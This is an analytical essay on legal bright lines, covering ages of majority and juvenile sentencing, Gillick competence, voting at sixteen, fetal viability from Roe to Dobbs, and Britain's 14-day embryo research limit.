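The older common law set different ages for different acts. According to a statement of it reprinted by The Legal Genealogist, a family history website, a boy could take the oath of allegiance at 12, choose his guardian at 14, act as an executor at 17 and sell his land at 21. At 14 he could also make a will for his personal property, if someone proved he had enough discretion. The old law thus used both fixed ages and individual assessment.

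Setting different legal ages for different decisions makes sense if abilities develop at different speeds. Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity*, a study of 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. They measured cognitive capacity, the basis of logical thinking, and psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations. Cognitive capacity reached adult levels at around 16, psychosocial maturity only after 18. The researchers call this a "maturity gap" and recommend a lower legal age for decisions that mainly need reasoning and a higher one where self-control matters more.

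The finding did not hold in every country. In her doctoral dissertation on the same number of people, *COMING OF AGE*, Icenogle (2018) found the expected pattern in the United States but many exceptions elsewhere. In Kenya and Jordan, for instance, at least one of the two measures showed no discernible pattern with age. In some other countries, self-control reached adult levels no later than reasoning did. She recommended separate legal ages "at least in the U.S." and said the implications for other countries were unclear. The published article's abstract makes the recommendation without that limit.

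The study was also cross-sectional. It compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they grew up, so some of the differences between age groups could come from when people were born. Its averages also do not show how many 16-year-olds are mature enough for a given task, which is what a lawmaker choosing a cutoff most needs to know.

Other American research supports the distinction. Berg reports that Grisso and colleagues found 11- to 13-year-olds less competent to stand trial than young adults, but no significant difference between young adults and 16- and 17-year-olds. Yet 15- and 16-year-olds are more likely than young adults to make false confessions. Many seem to understand a trial as well as adults do but to be less able to withstand an interrogation.

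If lawmakers had followed this research, people would be able to vote before they could drive. Voters have weeks to think, while a driver with friends in the car has to make quick decisions in the conditions where young people do worst. Britain lets people drive at 17 but, in general elections, has made them wait until 18 to vote. There may be other reasons for this; for example, some teenagers may need to drive to get to work. Having different ages for different activities is therefore not inconsistent in itself, but the actual ages only loosely match the order in which abilities develop.

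### The harshest punishments

The same kind of research has had its greatest legal effect on sentencing. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court abolished the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18. In *Graham v. Florida* (2010), it ended life without parole for juvenile crimes other than homicide. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), it struck down laws that made life without parole automatic for juvenile murderers. A judge can still sentence a juvenile murderer to life without parole after a hearing. The Brennan Center for Justice's *State Courts Advance Protections for Young Defendants Even as SCOTUS Slows Progress* explains that since *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021) the judge does not have to find that the offender is permanently incorrigible.

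The justices gave three reasons for treating juveniles differently. As Berg summarizes them, juveniles are more reckless, more open to pressure from friends, and less settled in character, so a terrible act is weaker evidence of what they will be like as adults. These were claims about most juveniles, and the justices accepted that some 17-year-olds are fully culpable. Justice Samuel Alito objected that a person aged 17 and a half who bombed a crowded mall would be treated as a child.

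Letting jurors weigh each offender's youth would be one answer to Alito, but prosecutors could then argue that youth counts against the offender. At the trial of Christopher Simmons, the defendant in *Roper*, his lawyer told the jurors that Simmons's age should make a huge difference. The prosecutor replied, "Seventeen years old. Isn't that scary?" Simmons was sentenced to death. A fixed line at 18 stopped prosecutors from using youth in this way to obtain a death sentence.

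The cutoff at 18 also produced results like the one in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *COMMONWEALTH v. Sheldon MATTIS*. In 2011 Mattis gave a gun to his friend Nyasani Watt and told him "to go handle that". Watt shot two people from behind, killing one. Watt was 17, so he could seek parole after fifteen years. Mattis, who had turned 18 about eight months earlier, received life without parole.

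Before deciding his appeal, the judges sent the case back to a lower court to gather evidence on brain development after 17. That court found that people aged 18 to 20 are about as impulsive as 16- and 17-year-olds in emotional situations. It also found that 18- to 20-year-olds are more easily influenced by friends than people over 21 and more capable of change than older adults, and that they take more risks for rewards than either people over 21 or people under 18.

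This last finding is a problem for any simple age limit. If the tendency to take risks rises and then falls with age, a 19-year-old may be less mature in this respect than a 16-year-old, so age does not reliably rank people by maturity. The finding also does not support keeping the limit at 18, because it suggests that the law withdraws its protection just as risk-taking is increasing.

In January 2024 the Massachusetts judges held that no one who was under 21 at the time of the crime could receive life without parole. Prosecutors had asked them to allow the sentence after an individual hearing, but the majority refused. Flaherty (2026) notes that Massachusetts was the first state to rule out the sentence for this age group. Courts in Washington and Michigan had banned only automatic sentences. The Death Penalty Information Center's *A retreat from the harshest punishments for emerging adult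 defendants* and The Sentencing Project's *Michigan Supreme Court finds mandatory life without parole sentences for people under* describe those rulings.

| Ruling | Court | Age at the crime | Punishment no longer allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Roper* (2005) | U.S. Supreme Court | Under 18 | Death penalty |
| *Graham* (2010) | U.S. Supreme Court | Under 18 | Life without parole for crimes other than homicide |
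| *Miller* (2012) | U.S. Supreme Court | Under 18 | Automatic life without parole |
| *Monschke* (2021) | Washington | 18 to 20 | Automatic life without parole |
| *Parks* (2022) | Michigan | 18 | Automatic life without parole |
| *Mattis* (2024) | Massachusetts | 18 to 20 | Any life without parole |
| *Taylor* and *Czarnecki* (2025) | Michigan | 19 and 20 | Automatic life without parole |

### Where the argument stops

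CommonWealth Beacon's *No life without parole for those under 21 SJC rules* quotes Justice Wendlandt of Massachusetts, who wrote that a child "does not go to bed on the eve of her eighteenth birthday" and wake up more prudent. The same is true of her twenty-first birthday, so on its own this sorites argument would extend the ban on life without parole to 90-year-olds.

The scientific argument can instead rest on comparing each age group with mature adults and drawing the line where the difference becomes small. But the experts gave no single age for this. In *Mattis* they agreed that the part of the brain most involved in controlling impulses keeps developing until the early to mid-twenties, and the psychologist Laurence Steinberg testified that the brain is largely mature as early as 22. The State Bar of Michigan (2025) reports that the judges in *Parks* recognized research reaching up to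 age 25, yet limited their ruling to 18-year-olds because Parks had been 18.

The Michigan judges in *Taylor* relied partly on other laws when they moved the line to 21. In a passage that the Juvenile Law Center (2026) quotes in a brief, they said that 19- and 20-year-olds are neurologically closer to juveniles than to older adults, and that "our society does not recognize these individuals as full adults until age 21". The justices in *Roper* had similarly relied in part on the ages for voting and the draft. Both courts had scientific reasons to move the line, but they chose the new age partly on the basis of custom.

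Brain research alone cannot settle the age, because it does not establish how much immaturity should excuse. The same findings can support very different ages. *The Logic and Value of the Presumption of Doli Incapax*, an article on young children in criminal law, explains that the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child relied on evidence that brains keep maturing beyond the teenage years. The committee concluded that the minimum age of criminal responsibility should be at least 14. Massachusetts used similar evidence to reach 21, but that alone does not make 14 too low, because the committee was considering whether to convict a child at all, while Massachusetts was considering whether an offender should ever have a chance of release.

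The severity of punishment is a second continuum on which judges have had to draw a line. A Michigan court later reviewed the life sentence of a woman who was 20 when she took part in a shooting that killed two people. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*, the court upheld the sentence because it allowed parole and was not automatic.

Some judges think courts should not move the line. The three dissenters in *Mattis* wrote that setting punishments is "an exclusively legislative function" (The Day, *Massachusetts high court rules younger adults cannot be sentenced to life without*). The dissenters in *Taylor* objected to reshaping the law based on a "parade of neuroscientific studies" (Ferguson, 2025, *Mich. Justices Bar Mandatory Life Terms For 19-, 20-Year-Olds*). A legislature would face the same uncertain evidence, but it could openly say it was compromising.

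Others would give up the fixed age. In *The Violence of Bright Lines* (2025), Woolfolk and Miller argue that the Supreme Court's rulings tie punishment more to birth date than to culpability. Terrell Woolfolk received life without parole for a crime he committed in his twenties. He saw people who had murdered intentionally at 17 get relief, while people a few months older who had killed unintentionally got none. Kathryn Miller, a defense lawyer, was interviewing possible clients in the same prison but did not meet him because his age ruled him out. Woolfolk and Miller want states to let anyone serving life without parole show that immaturity, impulsiveness or vulnerability contributed to the crime, and that they have changed.

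Their complaint is hard to answer in a case like Woolfolk's, because moving the line to 21 would only help people slightly younger than he was. But the prosecutor in *Roper* showed that when youth is left to argument, it can be used against the defendant. A hearing that could only reduce a sentence would avoid much of this danger. States could therefore keep a fixed age and add such hearings for offenders above it, a mixed system similar to the one Shust proposed. The hearings would still be a lot of work, since the Michigan rulings alone affected nearly 600 people, according to Law360's *How States Are Rethinking Life Without Parole For Youth*.

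### Judging the individual child

English medical law already combines a fixed age with individual assessment. Latey's committee unanimously recommended letting people consent to their own treatment at 16, and the 1969 Act allowed this. Below 16, doctors have to judge each child's maturity, under the House of Lords' 1985 decision in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority*.

Victoria Gillick, a mother of several young daughters, challenged official advice that a doctor could sometimes give contraception to a girl under 16 without telling her parents. She lost by three votes to two. Lord Scarman held that parents' right to decide about treatment ends when the child has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the doctor proposes. Lawyers call such a child "Gillick competent".

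The test depends on the treatment as well as the child. A 13-year-old might be competent to consent to stitches but not to choose between two cancer drugs. The test fits a child's abilities much better than an age cutoff could, but a doctor has to make a new judgment each time. Two careful doctors may disagree, so neither the child nor the parents can be sure of the answer beforehand.

Judges have also been reluctant to accept the test's consequences. In the early 1990s the Court of Appeal held that a court could override a competent child's refusal of treatment. A child who understands a treatment well enough to consent to it may therefore be unable to refuse it, which suggests that the judges were concerned about the outcome as well as the child's understanding.

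Age limits can also return informally. In 2020 the High Court advised that children of 13 or under were highly unlikely to be competent to consent to puberty blockers, drugs that delay puberty. The Court of Appeal set this guidance aside in 2021 and left the judgment to doctors. A general age would have defeated the purpose of assessing each child, though the High Court understandably wanted one because the question was difficult and many children were involved.

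Assessing each person's maturity suits medicine better than elections. A doctor must examine the patient anyway, and a mistake usually affects one child. In elections, a governing party would have an obvious reason to influence any test of young voters' maturity.

### Votes at sixteen

Scotland let 16- and 17-year-olds vote in its 2014 independence referendum, and both Scotland and Wales now let them vote in elections to their own parliaments. In July 2025 the British government announced that it would lower the voting age for UK general elections from 18 to 16 in time for the next one. Austria lowered its voting age for national elections to 16 in 2007.

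The maturity gap is one of the better arguments for a voting age of 16, because it weakens the main psychological objection to younger voters. Supporters add that many 16-year-olds work and pay tax, and that people who first vote while still living at home and in school may be more likely to keep voting.

Opponents reply that reasoning ability is not the same as political knowledge or independence, and that the law still treats 16-year-olds as children for many other purposes. They ask why someone who cannot sign a binding contract should help choose a government. The comparison is not decisive, because age limits on contracts protect young people from exploitation, and people do not need protection from their own votes. A stronger objection is that 18 is now widely understood as the start of adulthood, and that changing one age limit set at 18 will create pressure to change the others. Henley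 correctly made the same prediction about voting in 1967.

Evidence on turnout is moderately encouraging. In a survey for the Electoral Commission after the Scottish referendum, 75 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds said they had voted, compared with 54 percent of those aged 18 to 24. But people tend to overreport voting, and the referendum was unusually exciting. Eva Zeglovits and Julian Aichholzer avoided relying on self-reports by using official voter records from two Austrian cities, where 16- and 17-year-olds voted at higher rates than people aged 18 to 20. These findings are evidence against the worry that younger voters would stay at home, but they don't show that younger voters vote well.

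Lowering the voting age could also affect how juveniles are punished. Berg discusses the philosopher Gideon Yaffe's view that juveniles deserve lighter sentences because they have less say over the laws, rather than because they are immature. If he is right, giving 16-year-olds the vote would weaken their claim to leniency. Berg cites David Brink's reply that most of us would still recoil from punishing juveniles as harshly as adults even if they could vote. Brink's reply seems right, and it is a good reason to set the voting age and the age of adult punishment separately.

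### A line almost everyone crosses

People tolerate these rough limits partly because nearly everyone eventually gets past them. A 17-year-old who cannot vote will be able to at 18, and the adults who exclude her were once excluded too. This voting age therefore treats people far more equally over a whole life than it seems to on any one election day. Waiting does not help someone the law excludes because of ancestry, or a being that an AI's designers exclude because of its species.

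Growing older is less of a comfort when the decision cannot wait. A child who needs treatment at 14 gains little from being able to consent at 16. In sentencing it is no comfort, because the sentence depends on the offender's age on the day of the crime. Mattis was eight months past his eighteenth birthday that day, and getting older in prison did not change the age used for his sentence.

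## Fetal viability: a line that moves with medicine

For almost fifty years, American states could ban abortion only once the fetus was viable, meaning able to survive outside the woman's body. The week when that happens depends on what doctors can do, so the cutoff moved earlier as the care of premature babies improved, without any court deciding to move it. An age limit such as eighteen, by contrast, changes only when legislators or judges change it.

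### From *Roe* to *Casey*

The viability line comes from *Roe v. Wade* (1973), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Texas law that allowed abortion only to save the woman's life. Texas argued that life begins at conception and that the state could protect it from then on. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, declined to decide when life begins, because doctors, philosophers and theologians did not agree. The Court also held that "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment does not include the unborn.

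Blackmun instead weighed the woman's right to end her pregnancy against the state's interests in her health and in potential human life. Both interests grow during pregnancy, and he said that each becomes "compelling" at a certain point. The interest in her health became compelling at the end of the first trimester, because until then an abortion was no more likely to kill her than childbirth was. After that, states could regulate how doctors performed abortions. The interest in potential life became compelling at viability, after which states could ban abortion unless the woman needed it to preserve her life or health.

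Blackmun defined a viable fetus as one "potentially able to live outside the mother's womb, albeit with artificial aid". He put viability at about 28 weeks, or sometimes as early as 24. He chose viability because the fetus then presumably has "the capability of meaningful life outside the mother's womb".

This reason mostly repeats the definition. The legal scholar John Hart Ely, who favored legal abortion as a policy, complained in 1973 that the Court seemed to mistake "a definition for a syllogism". An argument would also have to show why the ability to survive outside the womb gives the state the power to ban abortion.

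An early draft of Blackmun's *Roe* opinion drew the line at the end of the first trimester. He told the other justices that this was arbitrary, but that viability might be equally arbitrary. He moved the line after colleagues pressed for a later one. Mills, Davis and Osborne recount in *Is Viability Dicta?* that Chief Justice John Roberts later cited Blackmun's papers to suggest that the viability line was never a binding part of *Roe*. This has some merit, since the Texas law banned nearly all abortions at every stage and the justices could have struck it down without choosing a week.

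Sandra Day O'Connor (1983), dissenting in *City of Akron v. Akron Center for Reproductive Health*, pointed out that both of *Roe*'s lines depended on medicine and were moving toward each other. Safer later abortions were pushing the line for protecting the woman's health toward birth, while the survival of more premature infants was pushing viability toward conception. She wrote that *Roe* was "on a collision course with itself". If the lines crossed, a state might be able to ban most abortions at 23 weeks to protect the fetus, yet be unable to require that the few it still allowed take place in a hospital. That would be odd but not contradictory, because the two lines protect different things. Her deeper objection was that a fetus is no less a potential life in the first weeks than at viability.

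*Planned Parenthood of Southeastern Pa. v. Casey* (O'Connor, Kennedy and Souter, 1992) helped remove the collision by dropping the trimester scheme and keeping viability as the main line. Before viability, a state could regulate abortion but could not put a substantial obstacle in the woman's way. After viability, it could ban abortion, with the same exceptions as under the trimester scheme.

The three justices wrote that legislatures may draw lines that appear arbitrary, but that courts must justify theirs, a stricter standard than Holmes applied to legislatures in *Louisville Gas*. Their main reason for drawing the line at viability was that a second life can then exist independently, so the state can fairly protect it even against the woman's wishes. They also thought that no other line was more workable, and that a woman who had not acted by then had, in a broad sense, consented to the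 state's intervention. The consent argument is weak when a woman first learns of a grave fetal abnormality from a scan at 20 weeks.

### How medicine sets the week

Under *Roe* and *Casey*, the legal cutoff was viability, and the week at which a fetus reached it depended on medicine. In 1976 the justices said that neither legislatures nor courts should place viability at a specific week. In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979) they left the decision to the attending physician, who had to judge whether a particular fetus had a "reasonable likelihood" of sustained survival. In practice, viability was a standard that doctors applied case by case rather than a bright line.

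The table shows how much an infant's survival depends on whether doctors give active treatment, such as putting a breathing tube in the windpipe or giving chest compressions. It covers infants born alive at 19 American academic hospitals from 2013 to 2018.

| Week of birth | Actively treated | Survival, all live births | Survival, actively treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 36.5% | 10.9% | 30.0% |
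| 23 | 88.5% | 49.4% | 55.8% |
| 24 | 97.9% | 69.9% | 71.4% |
| 25 | 99.1% | 79.2% | 79.9% |
| 26 | 99.5% | 87.6% | 88.1% |
| 27 | 99.4% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| 28 | 99.2% | 94.0% | 94.7% |

From 25 weeks on, the survival rate for all infants is almost the same as the rate for treated infants, because doctors treated nearly everyone. At 22 weeks, doctors treated 200 of 549 infants, and 60 of those 200 survived, or 30 percent. Because no untreated infant survived, the overall rate was the share treated multiplied by the survival rate of those treated, or about 11 percent. Treating all 549 would not necessarily have saved 30 percent of them, because doctors may have chosen to treat the infants with the best chances.

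The table also doesn't settle how likely survival must be to count as "reasonably" likely. If the chance must be more than half, viability begins at 24 weeks for all live births but at 23 weeks for treated infants. If one chance in four is enough, it begins at 23 and 22 weeks, respectively. The condition therefore contains another cutoff on a continuum, which the justices in *Roe* and *Casey* never specified as a number.

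They also did not explain what the word "meaningful" in *Roe* required. Of the survivors born before 27 weeks whom doctors fully examined at about age two, 21 percent had severe impairments of movement, thinking, sight or hearing. Most people would insist that these children's lives are meaningful, so the word probably requires only that a child live for more than a few hours.

Practice has changed quickly since then. The epidemiologist Nansi Boghossian and colleagues found that American hospitals actively treated 28.8 percent of infants born at 22 weeks in 2014 and 78.6 percent in 2023 (described in Bluvas 2025, *Increased efforts are shifting the point of viability to 22 weeks' gestation*). In *More babies born at 22 weeks are surviving*, the anti-abortion group Live Action reports from the same research that survival among all infants born at 22 weeks rose from 7.4 to 32 percent.

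If almost no untreated infants lived, these numbers imply that survival among treated infants rose from about 26 to 41 percent. If that rate had stayed at 26 percent, treating more infants would still have raised overall survival to about 20 percent. So roughly half of the improvement may have come from doctors' greater willingness to treat, assuming the additional infants they treated had similar prospects.

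Survival also depends on where an infant is born. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Active postnatal care associated with periviable infant survival rate* reports that American regions that treated more infants born at 22 weeks had higher survival at that age, while regional treatment rates made no significant difference from 23 to 25 weeks. In Japan, doctors resuscitated 85 percent of infants born at 22 weeks from 2018 to 2020, and 63 percent of those survived, according to the review *Artificial Womb Technology for Extremely Premature Neonates*. Most American infants born at 24 to 27 weeks survived. *Treatment status of extremely premature infants* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) found that only 20.7 percent of infants born at those ages survived at one Chinese center in the 2010s, and 73 percent died in the delivery room.

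Suppose a woman is 22 weeks and four days pregnant in an American state that bans abortion after viability. At hospital A, doctors treat every infant born at this stage, and 40% survive. At hospital B, two hours away, doctors give them only comfort care, and none survive. If doctors judge viability by survival at their own hospital, the fetus is viable at A but not at B. If they judge it by what the best hospital nearby could achieve, the fetus is viable at both, even though it would die if born at B.

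In 1973 a doctor at either hospital would have said the fetus was not viable, because the earliest point Blackmun mentioned was 24 weeks. The line may yet move below 22 weeks. Hyland (2025), in *Outcomes of infants born at 21 weeks*, examined births at an age for which the only previous data came from rare case reports.

This can also make a prediction come true. If doctors at hospital B do not treat infants born at 22 weeks because none survive there, none will survive, and the hospital's records will seem to confirm that 22 weeks is too early.

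### What is viability a proxy for?

Critics thought it absurd for a fetus's legal protection to depend on equipment. Dissenting in the Supreme Court case *Thornburgh v. American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists* (1986), Justice Byron White wrote that medical technology was "morally and constitutionally irrelevant", because the fetus itself does not change when it becomes viable. Justice John Paul Stevens replied that the state's interest grows as the fetus becomes more able to feel, survive and react to its surroundings. His reply supports giving more protection later in pregnancy, but it does not single out viability, because those abilities develop gradually and at different times.

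Justice Samuel Alito made a similar criticism in his majority opinion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court case that overturned *Roe* and *Casey*. The case concerned a Mississippi ban on most abortions after 15 weeks. Alito imagined a woman who is 24 weeks pregnant and travels from a city with advanced hospitals to a remote area. Her fetus may stop being viable on the way, and he asked how its constitutional status could depend on where she was. His main argument for overturning *Roe*, however, was that the Constitution does not mention abortion and that American history does not support a right to it.

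Alito's objection is strong if viability is a proxy for the nature or moral value of the fetus, because neither changes when a pregnant woman travels farther from a hospital. It is much weaker if the purpose is to identify when the fetus could live apart from the woman. That depends on medicine and on distance from a hospital, just as a patient's ability to live without a donor kidney depends on access to a dialysis machine.

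Blackmun later made this second argument himself, in his partial dissent in *Webster*, a 1989 Supreme Court case. He wrote that before viability a fetus cannot survive separately from the woman and so cannot reasonably be said to have rights distinct from hers. Ely had found this argument missing in *Roe*. It also explains why a newborn's helplessness is different, since any competent adult can feed a newborn, but only the pregnant woman can sustain a fetus at 18 weeks.

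People who oppose abortion give this difference less weight. Many hold that the fetus is a living human being from conception and is the same individual at 18 weeks as at 28. They see its complete dependence on one person as a reason to protect it more. Supporters of abortion rights reply that pregnancy uses a woman's body and puts her health at risk, and that the law requires nothing similar of anyone else. Many also think that a fetus unable to feel anything has no interests that could outweigh the woman's.

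Viability was partly a compromise between these positions. Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan, dissenting in *Dobbs*, defended it as a balance between the woman's freedom and the state's interest in a life that may become a child. That is a good argument for having a line somewhere in the middle of pregnancy, but it could also support a line at 20 weeks or 26.

Roberts wrote in a separate *Dobbs* opinion that the viability line "never made any sense" and should be discarded, but he would have kept a right to abortion that lasted long enough for a woman to have a reasonable opportunity to choose. He thought 15 weeks was enough. His test depends on how long women need to discover a pregnancy and decide, so better care for premature infants would not change it. But he did not name the earliest cutoff that would satisfy the test, and judges would have had to work that out in later cases.

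Artificial wombs are a useful test of the separability argument. Researchers have kept fetal lambs alive for up to four weeks in bags of fluid, hoping to help infants born as early as survival is now possible. If a far more advanced device could sustain an embryo from the first week, every embryo would be viable with artificial aid. Under *Roe*'s definition, a state could then ban abortion throughout pregnancy, although nothing about embryos or women had changed.

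Someone who accepts the separability argument would see this result as backwards. If a fetus can live elsewhere, the state no longer needs the woman to carry it and has less reason to make her continue the pregnancy. She would have a strong claim to have doctors transfer the fetus, but not necessarily to have them end its life. *Roe* did not separate these claims, because in 1973 ending a pregnancy before viability always meant the death of the fetus.

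The same problem already exists in a milder form. After viability, American states have usually required women to stay pregnant rather than offering them early delivery, even though the reason for the line was that the fetus could live without them. The best defense of this requirement is that delivery at 24 weeks might kill or disable a child whom a few more months of pregnancy would protect. But this defense relies on harm to the child as well as separability.

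### Britain's fixed week

British law once combined an age threshold with a test of whether the fetus could be born alive. A 1929 Act made it a crime to destroy a child "capable of being born alive", and presumed that a fetus met this test from 28 weeks. The Abortion Act 1967 allowed abortion on medical grounds but left the older crime in place. A doctor who performed an abortion at 26 weeks could therefore still be guilty if the prosecution proved that the fetus could have been born alive.

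In 1990 Parliament replaced this arrangement with a limit of 24 weeks for most abortions. There is no time limit if the woman's life is at risk, if she faces grave permanent injury, or if there is a substantial risk that the child would be seriously disabled. In ordinary cases, the limit in Great Britain depends only on how far along the pregnancy is, so a doctor doesn't have to consider the quality of the nearest neonatal unit.

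The legal limit on abortion does not automatically move when survival improves. *Changes in admissions, care processes and outcomes*, a study of premature infants in England and Wales, found that deaths among those born extremely preterm fell by an average of 2 percent a year from 2013 to 2022, but the limit remained at 24 weeks. In 2008, members of Parliament had voted 304 to 233 against lowering it to 22 weeks.

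Viability still influences the British debate, because people who want a lower limit often cite the survival of very premature babies. Members of Parliament can weigh survival rates against other considerations, such as the needs of women who discover a pregnancy late. Under *Roe* and *Casey*, the same evidence could move the legal line without a vote. A neonatal team that began treating infants at 22 weeks could unintentionally shorten the time in which other women could lawfully have abortions.

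The fixed week is easier to apply and leaves elected officials responsible for it, but it can become outdated, as the age of majority did when it was 21. The viability standard stays current, but it makes doctors guess how a court would judge their prediction, sometimes with criminal penalties if they guess wrong.

### The line after *Dobbs*

No new federal line replaced viability. Under *Dobbs*, states may ban abortion at any stage if judges can find a rational basis for the law, a very easy test to pass. Idaho bans almost all abortions, and Florida bans most after six weeks. Other states have kept viability by statute or added it to their constitutions, where legislators cannot easily remove it.

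Voters put viability into the constitutions of Michigan in 2022, Ohio in 2023, and Arizona, Missouri and Montana in 2024. A similar amendment in Florida won 57 percent of the vote but needed 60 to pass, according to Angelus News' *3 states reject abortion ballots, while 7 states expand abortion*.

On November 3, 2026, Nevadans approved a viability amendment for the second time, as their constitution requires. KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026) also reports that Missourians rejected a proposal to replace their two-year-old viability right with a ban that had few exceptions. In Nevada, 63 percent of voters supported abortion rights, as did 55 percent in Missouri, according to The New Republic's *3 Out of 4 States With Abortion on Ballot Vote to Increase* (2026). In Idaho, 56 percent voted against a law that would have restored access.

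A constitutional right to abortion does not guarantee access. About a year after Missouri's 2024 vote, Moseley-Morris reported in *Ballot questions on abortion in Missouri, Idaho* that access had largely not returned, because other state laws remained in force while courts considered them. Most patients still had to travel out of state.

Voters also do not know exactly which week they have chosen. The Christian Science Monitor's *Conservatives swept the election. How did abortion measures do at the ballot?* (2024) described viability in Missouri as usually occurring after 21 weeks. Angelus News put Arizona's line at about 24 weeks, and Mundo Now's *Abortion Rights 2026* (2026) gave 22 to 24 weeks for Nevada.

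Some of the new amendments also define viability more narrowly than *Roe* did. Blackmun counted a fetus as viable even if it needed artificial aid to survive. Under the amendments in Michigan, Arizona and Missouri, a fetus is viable only if it is significantly likely to survive without "extraordinary medical measures", and the professional treating the woman makes that judgment. This could keep the line from moving earlier as technology improves, but only if people agree on what is extraordinary.

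They may disagree even about ventilators. At the 19 hospitals in the table, every infant born at 22 weeks who lived more than twelve hours received mechanical ventilation, as did two thirds of those born at 28 weeks. If ventilators count as extraordinary, many infants whom neonatal doctors routinely save were not viable before birth. Otherwise, the definition does little to stop the line from moving as medicine improves.

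Virginia's voters avoided most of this problem. In November 2026, 62 percent approved an amendment that protects abortion through the second trimester, and afterward in certain cases. The second trimester ends at about 28 weeks, roughly where Blackmun placed viability in 1973, but unlike viability, that endpoint will not move as care for premature infants improves.

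## The 14-day embryo limit: a number chosen by committee

In Britain it is a crime to keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The limit comes sooner if the primitive streak appears first, according to the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA guidance on the 1990 Act). The primitive streak is a thickening of cells that marks where the body's head-to-tail axis will form.

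Abortion law weighs the interests of the fetus against those of the pregnant woman. Embryos in a dish are outside any woman's body, so the 14-day limit depends more directly on what people think an embryo is owed. The limit is an odd form of protection, because it requires researchers to end the embryo's life by day 14.

### Sixteen members and no agreed answer

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory, was born in 1978. In 1982 the British government set up the sixteen-member Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report, usually called the Warnock Report, recommended the 14-day limit.

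The members disagreed about how much protection an embryo should have. Three opposed all experiments because an embryo can become a person. Four would allow research on embryos left over from fertility treatment, but not the creation of embryos for research. The other nine supported both.

The committee asked how people ought to treat an embryo rather than when life or personhood begins, because it thought any answer to the second question would mix facts with moral judgments. Even the three members who opposed all experiments wrote that when a person begins is a matter for decision, not a question of fact.

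Each stage of development depends on the one before, and the committee found no single stage after which research clearly had to stop. It still concluded that "some precise decision must be taken" to calm public anxiety. The groups that gave evidence had suggested several limits.

| Days after fertilisation | What happens | Who suggested a limit there |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The embryo starts to implant in the womb | Some of the groups giving evidence |
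| 11 to 13 | Implantation ends | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| 14 | The primitive streak is about to appear | British Medical Association |
| 17 | Early neural development begins | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| 22 to 23 | The neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, begins to close | People who thought only pain mattered |

The committee's main biological reason for the limit was the primitive streak, which most authorities said appears at about day 15. Two streaks sometimes form in one embryo, which then becomes identical twins, and the committee believed this was the last point at which twinning could happen. It described the streak as the start of the embryo's individual development. A limit just before the streak appeared also suited those who favoured the end of implantation as the cutoff, and it came well before the embryo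 had any nervous system that could feel pain.

The twinning argument has weaknesses. A flatworm cut in half can grow into two worms, but it was one worm beforehand, so the ability to split does not rule out being an individual. The timing of twinning is also uncertain. MercatorNet's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule for embryo experimentation* notes that twinning may in rare cases occur as late as day 21, and that some researchers dispute the standard account of how it happens.

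### Why a number of days

In 2017 Warnock explained why the committee had counted days instead of naming a stage of development. If the law had named a stage, a scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could reply that it was developing unusually slowly, and experts would have to investigate every case. With a limit in days, "everyone can count up to 14", and inspectors can check a laboratory's records.

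Warnock admitted that the 14-day limit was partly arbitrary, since it could have been slightly different. Holmes said much the same about legal lines in *Louisville Gas*. Warnock's account is more useful to someone drawing a new line, because it separates two decisions. The committee used biology and moral argument to find a reasonable range, then chose a number within it that was easy to enforce.

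Parliament adopted the limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, but added the appearance of the primitive streak as a second test. The streak can only shorten the 14 days, so the problem of slow embryos does not return, but researchers have to watch for embryos that develop quickly.

A number also let people agree on a rule without agreeing on the reason for it. One committee member might care about individuality and another about pain, and both could accept day 14. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. BMJ's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule* (2021) calls the limit "a clever fudge" between incompatible views. People who believed that an embryo has a full right to life from fertilisation still lost, though the law was stricter than it would have been with no limit.

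The disadvantage of the 14-day limit is that nobody can say exactly what it is for. Kolber makes this complaint about lines drawn in the dark. People could leave the purpose unsettled as long as every embryo developed in the usual way and the limit stayed at 14 days.

According to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, a U.S. government report suggested 14 days in 1979, before Britain's Warnock Report did. Congress never made the limit law, although American scientists still use it as a guide. Many other countries adopted some version of it, and the Science Museum's *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab?* counted twelve with the limit in law.

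### A limit nobody could reach

For its first 26 years the Act banned something no one knew how to do. Most laboratory embryos lived three to five days, and according to Warnock none had lived more than nine. In 2016 a Cambridge team led by the biologist Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz kept human embryos alive for 13 days. Prospect's *Should the 14-day limit on embryo research be extended?* reports that the team stopped there to comply with the law.

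The limit now hindered research into the third and fourth weeks of development, when the embryo forms the layers of cells from which its organs develop. Scientists know little about this period in humans, and studying it might help explain miscarriage and spina bifida, a condition in which the spine does not form properly. Sarah Norcross, director of the Progress Educational Trust, a British fertility charity, says the limit also discourages projects that only come close to day 14 (PET).

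Warnock nevertheless opposed an extension for the time being. She accepted that scientists could learn a surprising amount from even two or three more days, and said her caution was entirely political. She feared that opponents would use the change to attack embryo research as a whole, and wanted researchers to make full use of the second week first.

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines influence laboratories worldwide, removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited activities. It replaced the fixed limit with specialist review where national law allowed such work. The change did not affect British law.

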